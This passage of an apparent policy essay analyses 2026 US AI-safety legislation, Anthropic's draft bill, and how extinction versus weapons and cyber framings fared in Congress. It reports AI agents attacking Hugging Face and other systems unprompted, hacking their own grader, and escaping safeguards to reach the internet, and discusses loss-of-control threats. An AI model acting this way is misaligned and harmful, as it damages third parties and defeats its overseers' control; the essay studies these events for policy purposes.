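Anthropic's draft reverses that sequence. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites *Politico*, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, it would leave open the route Lutnick took in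 June.

The draft is narrower than what Anthropic had proposed four months earlier. In June the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That test does not mention imminence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also listed four dangers: biology, cyber, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research and so amplify the other three. Reports of the October test for blocking a model include only the first three. Automated AI research kills nobody directly, so it is hard to fit into a definition based on deaths and damage, but many people who fear extinction consider it the most important of the four.

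Both federal texts would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic had written in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Critics of the October draft therefore asked whether it was strong enough to justify displacing state rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because officials would have little power to write detailed rules and would find it harder to order a shutdown. He also noted that the government would not license the auditors, who might then compete for customers by being lenient.

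Neither text was close to becoming law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped a combined bill would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On November 5, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) described Anthropic's draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

### The test applied to two invented models

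Suppose the Commerce Department asks a judge to halt two models under Anthropic's draft. Suppose also that experts agree on the odds, though in practice they never would.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage | The model escapes control and kills all 8 billion people |
| Probability | 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Period | Within months | Within ten years |
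| Expected harm | $200 million | 800,000 deaths |
| Meets the test? | Yes | Probably not |

Model A meets the test even though its expected harm (size times probability) is a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. The judge has to consider how large the attack would be if it happened, rather than the average over all outcomes. The danger is also foreseeable, close in time and one of the three listed kinds.

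Model B is far worse by any calculation that counts all lives equally. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs of a regulation. At that value, 800,000 expected deaths come to at least $8 trillion, or 40,000 times the expected damage from Model A. Escape from control is a listed route, and the number of deaths would be 160 million times the threshold. But a disaster that will almost certainly not happen, and that might be ten years away if it does, is hardly imminent in the ordinary sense.

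The department's lawyers would have one good argument, based on *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land. The US Supreme Court explained that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if its effects come later. If Model B could copy itself onto other computers next week and become impossible to recall, the threat would exist now. The House sponsors define an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which allows this reading even more easily. A judge would still have to accept that odds of 1 in 10,000 are enough, and neither text sets a minimum probability.

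### Provable harm and the gravest risk

Cimino defended the draft in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the threshold came directly from California law and that Anthropic was open to reviewing it. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so "it makes sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard". He compared that power to those courts already have over urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

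There are reasons for this beyond a company protecting its products. Judges decide on evidence that both sides can dispute. The department could show a judge that Model A can break into a test network, as the British institute found with Mythos Preview, but it has no comparable demonstration that a model could cause human extinction. If a forecast were enough, an official could shut down any capable model by finding a sufficiently worried expert. Bullock, who wanted stronger powers, conceded that emergency powers would be the easiest for a president to abuse against a disliked AI company, a risk Anthropic had reason to consider after June.

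Critics reply that such a test leaves out the danger Anthropic itself warns about. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes several of them. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the extinction framing, said that the draft would make it even harder for a court to block an AI "that threatens all humanity". Nathan Calvin pointed to requirements other than imminence. The department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin also thought the draft might stop state courts from using powers they already have.

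Mowshowitz himself objects to Cimino's comparison because mistakes with ordinary workplace and chemical dangers can usually be corrected, while a permanent loss of control could not be. He adds that workplace-safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He thinks the government should likewise be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards, which is roughly the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

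Some objections to the threshold are weaker because it limits only the government's power to block a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) suggests that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people, but Cimino says that companies would remain liable for smaller harms. Mowshowitz argues that the threshold would have made the law useless in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the attack killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. He is right about blocking a model, but the proposed reporting rules are broader. The House sponsors count any loss of control as a critical safety incident, with no minimum harm, and Cimino says Anthropic's draft covers a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. California's law is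 weaker on reporting, since a company has to report a loss of control under that heading only if it causes death or injury.

Lowering the threshold would not answer the objection about Model B. A threshold of five deaths would exclude Model B just as 50 does, because the problem is the timing and the odds.

Other areas of law do deal with unlikely disasters, though usually through permits rather than emergency orders. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of about 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early release of radiation from a reactor. Model B's annual risk is the same if the danger is spread evenly over ten years. Nuclear regulators can use such small numbers because an operator has to make its case before the reactor starts and engineers have failure records for pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for AI systems that escape control, so the 1 in 10,000 in the example could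 be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

One part of the FRONTIER Act resembles the nuclear approach. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both "probability and magnitude". The verifiers would not consider imminence, so 800,000 expected deaths would count heavily against Model B. But the Secretary's emergency power would still depend on imminence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verifiers and supports the bill, asked Congress for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

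## Extinction warnings in Washington, September to December 2026

The American laws and bills with a harm threshold do not mention extinction. But in the second week of September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Over the summer, AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had broken into real systems.

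### Break-ins by AI agents

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Senator Bernie Sanders later cited a more serious case. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he said the Australian prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system.

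Amodei was more worried about what stronger agents would do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be hundreds of times the minimum in California's law, but the forecast is about property damage and depends on abilities that the July agents had not shown.

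### A warning from inside Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon posted on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Several Anthropic employees supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that this could happen in the next few years.

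Coxon had far less standing than the company heads who signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he also had less to gain. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting Amodei set the pace of AI development because Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That objection was harder to make against Coxon, who had given up those shares two months before the largest public offering on record.

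Members of Congress reacted quickly and in different ways. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had already written with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Moran himself urged caution and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

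House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027. Some Democrats were also unconvinced. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

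The Pentagon rejected the warning. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a speech by Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who described the warnings as little more than fear of data centers and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. He thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's employees, because his department was in a legal dispute with the company and was moving its classified work to other suppliers.

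On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" in a post quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In June, his administration had taken only three days to restrict two models over a hacking risk. Some members of Congress had now accepted the extinction framing, but Trump, who could act faster than Congress and veto its bills, had not.

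### The Senate talks

For about a week it looked as if the Senate might act anyway. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was drafting it with Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

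Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the main idea under debate, a "duty of care". The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. California's SB 1047 had contained a similar duty, but later state laws left it out after Newsom vetoed the bill. A federal version would have been a much heavier obligation than publishing a safety framework.

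By September 29, nineteen days after the earlier report, the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said he was frustrated and that the committee could not vote before the lame-duck session after the election.

In mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked the leaders of Congress for a vote on their 2025 bill on compulsory government tests. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could wreak havoc on the country's cyber infrastructure. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess and warned against smothering American innovation.

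On September 16 a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals tried to influence whatever the Senate wrote. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), they wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included groups that have long worked on extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which usually have other concerns.

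The coalition's requests were more ordinary than the description of the danger. It wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models before companies use them, even internally, and Congress to let states go further. It did not ask for a pause or a ban. A senator who thought the extinction warning absurd could have accepted every request because of the break-ins alone, which may be why so many different groups could sign.

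### Agreements outside Congress

On September 23, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported their appeal for UN action and a new bill from Sanders that day. The Council is perhaps the closest thing to a suitable audience for a warning on humanity's behalf, because its members include the rival powers and it can issue binding resolutions. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, so it has the problem that Sears found in earlier cases.

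Two days later the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on the technology. Amodei welcomed both. Neither country accepted a limit on what it could build. The channel could help if an escaped AI agent crossed a border and one government mistook it for an attack by the other. That is a danger from loss of control, but a much smaller one than extinction.

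Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, so signing the accord probably did not mean he accepted the extinction framing, though it does show that he felt some need to respond.

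### Van Hollen's list

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On November 18, the evening before Anthropic's shares began trading, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland posted a video about what Congress should do with AI. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* quotes the video at length. Van Hollen was campaigning to replace Chuck Schumer as Senate Democratic leader, so he had reason to choose positions his colleagues could support.

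Van Hollen named two referent objects in two sentences when he called AI's rapid development "extremely dangerous for humanity" and then asked Congress to "protect the American people". His list of tasks was similarly mixed and included "the very urgent matter of bioweapons and cyberattacks", electricity bills, privacy, and liability for companies whose models get onto the internet by themselves. At the end he said "we need to consider banning recursive self-improvement".

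In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one. Some fear the process could soon run too fast for people to check it. Van Hollen described it as AI training AI "beyond human capacity to intervene" and said it could put everyone at risk.

He used his most urgent words for biology and cyber but proposed no particular measure against them. For self-improvement, he raised the drastic option of a ban but committed only to considering it. This combination suits a politician who wants to be taken seriously both by colleagues who care about terrorism and by people who fear extinction. He can describe the first group's concern as the most urgent while telling the second that a ban is possible.

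### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei published a more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which begins from the claim that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

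On this account, the developer is responsible for both dangers, so one regulator can deal with them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile American opinion column, summarize the five rules Amodei wants in the same way. The last column of the table below contains an assessment of each rule based on what it would do.

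| Principle | What the law would require | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, not only before release; public disclosure of serious incidents | Both |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders for biology, cyber and loss of control; power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Both |
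| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with access like an employee's | Mainly loss of control |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Loss of control |
| Pacing | Power to block models above a set level of capability that lack matching safeguards | Both |

The speed limit would do little about weapons or hacking, because a terrorist could misuse a model on the day it was released whether or not the company was using it for research. The limit is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him calling full self-improvement without human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

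Amodei had already listed automated research alongside the other dangers in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, but Anthropic's October draft bill was narrower. In November he gave automated research its own rule and wanted officials to be able to block models that posed no imminent risk. Officials could therefore use his fifth principle to block the hypothetical Model B described earlier without proving imminent danger, provided it passed the capability threshold and lacked the required safeguards.

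Anthropic also acted on its own by moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", so Sanders's supporters at Common Dreams (2026) overstated these measures when they described them as halting development of the most advanced models.

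The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that once AI starts building its successors, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, so by Amodei's standard the law might be enough, but the voluntary wait would not be.

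These totals are upper limits unless an agency extends the waits, because researchers could keep working with older models during them. The waits also make the usual objection about China more serious. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 12 to 18 months could use up that whole lead unless Chinese companies also slowed down.

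Hot Air makes a cruder version of the objection, arguing that slowing the frontier is impossible because Amodei's law would bind only American companies. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it, and he supports three bills on chips. This could work, but Chinese officials would have to cooperate with a government that is trying to hold China back. After his September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

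Conservatives were unenthusiastic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI was a partial exception. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day proposing evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

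Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Amodei's fears, supports mandatory risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he expects a company that dislikes them to satisfy the law while revealing little. He also thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the effect of these measures depends largely on who writes the detailed rules and whether they can enforce them.

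### Sanders's ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further than all of this in September, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

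The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one with sufficient capabilities "to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The second part writes the extinction framing into a legal definition. It sets no minimum number of deaths, does not require the danger to be imminent, and does not require a judge to estimate its probability. Because it also covers disempowerment, it can apply without any deaths.

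Officials would instead have to prove that a model could overthrow humanity, which is perhaps even harder to show than a probability because they cannot safely test it. The first half of the definition has a different problem, because regulators would have to decide how many abilities together are too many. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at certain tasks for decades.

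Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech on December 2, calling AI a "national emergency" and a threat to "the very future existence of the human race". This is almost purely the language of securitization. However, Sanders had no power as a senator to declare a national emergency, and the president, who did have that power, had called the danger a hoax.

Most of Sanders's evidence consisted of incidents and quotations from insiders and scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, two researchers who had left Google DeepMind. He cited the Australian break-in and the British prime minister's statement that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also pointed to recent failures in air travel, banking and email, and suggested that such incidents could be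 "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". An outage can have many causes, so these failures are weak evidence about AI unless investigators trace them to it.

Casar answered Amodei's November essay by demanding that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. The two sides largely agree about the danger, but they disagree about whether to build such systems. Amodei thinks careful companies can build them safely and that an authoritarian state might otherwise build them first, while Casar and Sanders do not want anyone to try.

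### Speech and binding acts

| Event | Date in 2026 | Step on the traction scale |
|---|---|---|
| Senate talks on a duty of care | Stalled by September 29 | Speech |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sponsors asked for a vote in September | Speech |
| Coalition letter | September 16 | Outside the scale, because no government acted |
| Sanders-Casar bill | September 23; Sanders's speech on December 2 | Speech |
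| UN Security Council briefing | September 23 | Speech, by executives rather than officials |
| US-China channel and dialogue | September 25 | Close to a mandated body, but for incidents |
| White House accord | September 29 | Speech, because the promises are voluntary |
| Van Hollen's appeal | November 18 | Speech |
| Amodei's five principles | November 30 | Outside the scale, because he holds no office |

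None of these events imposed a binding duty on an AI developer. California enacted rules for independent auditors of AI around the time of Coxon's post, according to The Korea Daily, but its legislators must have done most of the work before he wrote it. The companies slowed down more than any government required. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI held back the training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

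### Break-ins or insiders

There are two accounts of why so many members of Congress started to talk about extinction in September. One is that the break-ins made the claim that AI could cause extinction believable, because people had now seen AI agents attack targets that nobody had given them. The other is that people inside the AI companies persuaded lawmakers by saying plainly what they feared.

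The timing suggests that the insiders' warnings had more influence than the break-ins. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, and METR described the agents' behavior on August 26, but the rush of statements and proposals began after Coxon's post on September 8. Solender dates several new efforts across party lines to the week after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. However, Congress is usually away in August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on September 7, so members might have reacted to the break-ins that week even if Coxon had kept quiet. The Senate bill also cannot have been entirely a response to his post, since senators were close to introducing it two days later.

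Events in 2023 weaken the case that testimony alone caused the 2026 rush to write bills against extinction. The heads of three leading AI companies endorsed the extinction statement in 2023, and they had much more authority than Coxon, a researcher with four months at Anthropic. American lawmakers listened but did not rush to write bills as they did in 2026. By then the models were much stronger and agents had broken into real systems. Coxon, unlike the executives, had also given up money to speak, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the break-ins.

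People cited different evidence for different claims. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins and said that doubts about damage to cyber infrastructure were gone. The coalition cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers and called the risk plausibly existential, as did Sanders in December. Amodei attributed his change of mind in September to the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build AI. As head of Anthropic, he would have known what its staff believed without hearing it from Coxon.

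Michael mocked tweets and the anonymous Democrat doubted Coxon's judgement, but neither skeptic is on record as denying that the agents broke in. An attack with a named victim and a published investigation is harder to dismiss than a prediction, which a listener can reject by doubting the person who makes it.

The most likely explanation is that the testimony set off the surge and introduced the word "extinction", while the break-ins kept many lawmakers from treating the idea as science fiction. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants strong regulation, names both the Hugging Face attacks and Coxon's resignation as the events that did most to build support in Congress. They happened too close together to measure their effects separately. A record of what each member said between July 16 and September 8 would be a better test, as would a future break-in that no insider comments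 on.

### Votes and the veto

The new Congress meets in January 2027. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat votes the same way, the number of Republican votes they need depends on what Trump does.

| Goal | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
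| Override a veto in the House | 290, if all members vote | Up to 40 |

Getting four Republican senators to support a bill seems feasible, since Hawley and a few others already want rules for AI. Getting eleven would be much harder, and Wiblin thinks Congress would have to weaken the bill considerably to win their votes, perhaps until it was not worth having.

He suggests several ways around the veto. Congress could begin with measures that both parties support, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, tightening controls on chip exports and protecting whistleblowers. It could attach money for CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, to a defense or spending bill that a president would find hard to veto. Senators could question Trump's nominees about AI and reject those they disagree with. Committees could also, without needing the president's signature, make company staff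 testify under oath about escaped agents and how far they have automated their own research.

Chip controls and protection from theft are mostly aimed at China. They would fit easily into the narrow framing and would leave American companies free to build systems that improve themselves. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches would do more to address loss of control, but Wiblin is less sure they have enough votes to pass. The speed limit Amodei wants, which Van Hollen might turn into a ban, is in neither group.

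Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the threat of a veto. He hopes it will push an eager Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without harming innovation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to set up a new expert agency instead. They point out that without a statute the government falls back on improvised measures such as the June directive, which it lifted after informal negotiations.

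Wiblin expects only another shock, at least as great as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, to change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him. He advises people to draft laws before it comes and guesses that the slogan afterwards will be "ban superintelligence". Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

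## Why the weapons and cyber framings gained more ground

Between 2023 and December 2026, governments imposed several binding duties on AI developers, and none of the main ones was based on the claim that AI could end humanity. The table rates the cases on the five-step scale of policy traction. Loss of control has its own column because officials often treated it as a danger to one country or its public, which puts it between the two framings.

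| Step | Weapons and cyberattack | Loss of control, as a danger to a country or the public | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Senators' response to Amodei, 2023; bills on DNA screening, 2026 | Kyle's Munich speech, 2025; FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Von der Leyen's speech, 2023; calls for action in Congress and the Sanders-Casar ban, 2026 |
| Mandated body | CAISI under its 2025 mandate | Britain's AI Security Institute under its 2025 mandate | Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023, for one item on its list |
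| Testing | British and US tests of new models since 2024 | British research on whether models would sabotage safety work, 2026 | None under that name |
| Binding duty | Biden's order, 2023 to 2025; SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025; DNA screening for federally funded buyers, 2026 | Biden's order; SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None |
| Extraordinary measure | The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models | None | None |

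The weapons and cyber framing gained more ground than the extinction framing, but the size of the gap depends on where one puts loss of control. Warnings about weapons and hacking led to an extraordinary measure, the June order. The extinction framing got beyond speech once, in 2023, when Britain put a complete loss of human control on its new institute's list. Loss of control in the more limited sense did far better, as legislators wrote it into the same duties as weapons and cyberattack. If that counts as part of the extinction framing, only the June order puts the weapons and cyber framing ahead.

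The gap narrowed in late 2026, though only in speeches and drafts. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that people familiar with the Senate negotiations said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill. On September 14, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models as well as a duty of care. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for a law before the midterms was "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) connects the lack of consensus with Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

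After the election, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described emerging support in both parties for ideas ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence. The leaders who will control the Senate's agenda used narrower language. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the weeks before the vote, Schumer's spokeswoman had promised legislation on the risks to "our national security, workers, and consumers" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), a list that does not mention risks to humanity as a whole.

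National security has also served as a reason to regulate less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies such as Google presented AI to the Trump administration as a global competition whose winner policy decisions would determine. Once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, any limit on American companies can look like choosing to lose that competition. Trump's January 2025 order used national security this way. So warnings about specific routes to harm gained ground, while the general appeal to security supported arguments both for and against regulation.

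Six explanations for the gap are plausible. They overlap, and the cases number only about a dozen, most of them American, so any ranking is a judgement. From most support to least, they are:

1. Agencies and laws for dealing with weapons and hacking already existed.
2. The remedies cost AI developers less.
3. Officials could test for the danger.
4. There was a human adversary.
5. Experts dispute the extinction claim.
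6. A state can act for a nation, while no authority acts for humanity.

### Agencies and laws that already existed

Lutnick could act within three days of Fable 5's launch because Congress had passed an export control law in 2018 and his department already sent license letters to chip companies. An official who fully accepted the extinction warning would have had no comparable statute. Sanders's bill would first have to create a new federal department.

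In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers turn this point into advice. They thought that security officials were overlooking some serious dangers because public debate had split between present harms, such as bias, and quarrels about extinction. They sort crises by how much of a state's capacity each one uses. Emergencies and disasters call for a local or regional response. A catastrophe needs the highest level of national response, and because the state cannot manage it at first, it kills many people or ruins much of the economy. An existential event would overwhelm every state.

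Drexel and Withers give two main reasons to talk to security officials about catastrophes. The AI capabilities that could cause one are closer to being developed, and many AI catastrophes would be new versions of dangers the government already prioritizes, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial collapse. Officials then only have to accept a new cause for a familiar disaster. *Why do governments refer to existential risks*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argues that security budgets are huge and that anyone who wants some of that money for existential risk has to present it as a threat to national security.

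Drexel and Withers's advice suits its audience, but the definition has a weakness because it sorts dangers by whether a state could cope with them afterwards, not by whether it could prevent them. No government could respond to human extinction, but it could require tests and safeguards that make extinction less likely. Drexel and Withers list loss of control among the technical problems that could contribute to a catastrophe, so an official who followed their advice could still work on loss of control.

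Existing institutions can also keep new ones from forming. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Cruz replied that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV). In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Funding also tends to go to existing institutions. A report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), describes a House bill co-written by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current funding.

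Britain is the main case against this explanation. In 2023 it turned a months-old task force into an institute for advanced AI and included loss of control in its remit from the start. California also wrote a new law. Existing powers therefore seem to matter most for speed and for reaching the top step of the scale, but they do not guarantee either, as the slow progress of DNA screening shows.

### What the remedy costs developers

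California's SB 1047 and SB 53 offer something close to a controlled comparison, because they covered nearly the same routes to catastrophe and reached the same governor within about a year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which imposed a duty to prevent disasters, and signed SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act likewise became law only after losing its ban on unsafe releases.

Newsom followed the same pattern in September 2026. He signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse points out that neither law requires the kill switch that SB 1047 would have mandated.

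In these cases the danger stayed roughly the same while the burden changed, and the lighter version became law. Other things also changed, including the quality of the drafting and the companies' attitude, so cost may not fully explain the result. Voters also seem to prefer moderate remedies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21. But the same voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, so they were not simply choosing whatever would cost companies least.

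The June order against Anthropic does not fit the explanation that governments prefer less burdensome remedies. Officials justified it by a cyber threat, yet it was probably the heaviest burden that any government in the table placed on a developer. The burden of a remedy is also a better predictor of whether it will pass than of which danger will get attention. It helps explain the gap between the framings only because people who fear extinction tend to ask for more, such as the six-month pause proposed in 2023 or Sanders's ban.

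### Dangers that officials can test

Mythos Preview is the best evidence for this explanation. Its cyber abilities led Trahan to support a wider federal bill, and the British institute could show what the model did on a simulated network. Lutnick made the preference official when he instructed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks.

Companies and governments acted on the bioweapon framing before researchers had published a laboratory trial of AI uplift, so trial results can't explain why they acted. It seems to have been enough that officials already believed in the danger and could imagine a test for it.

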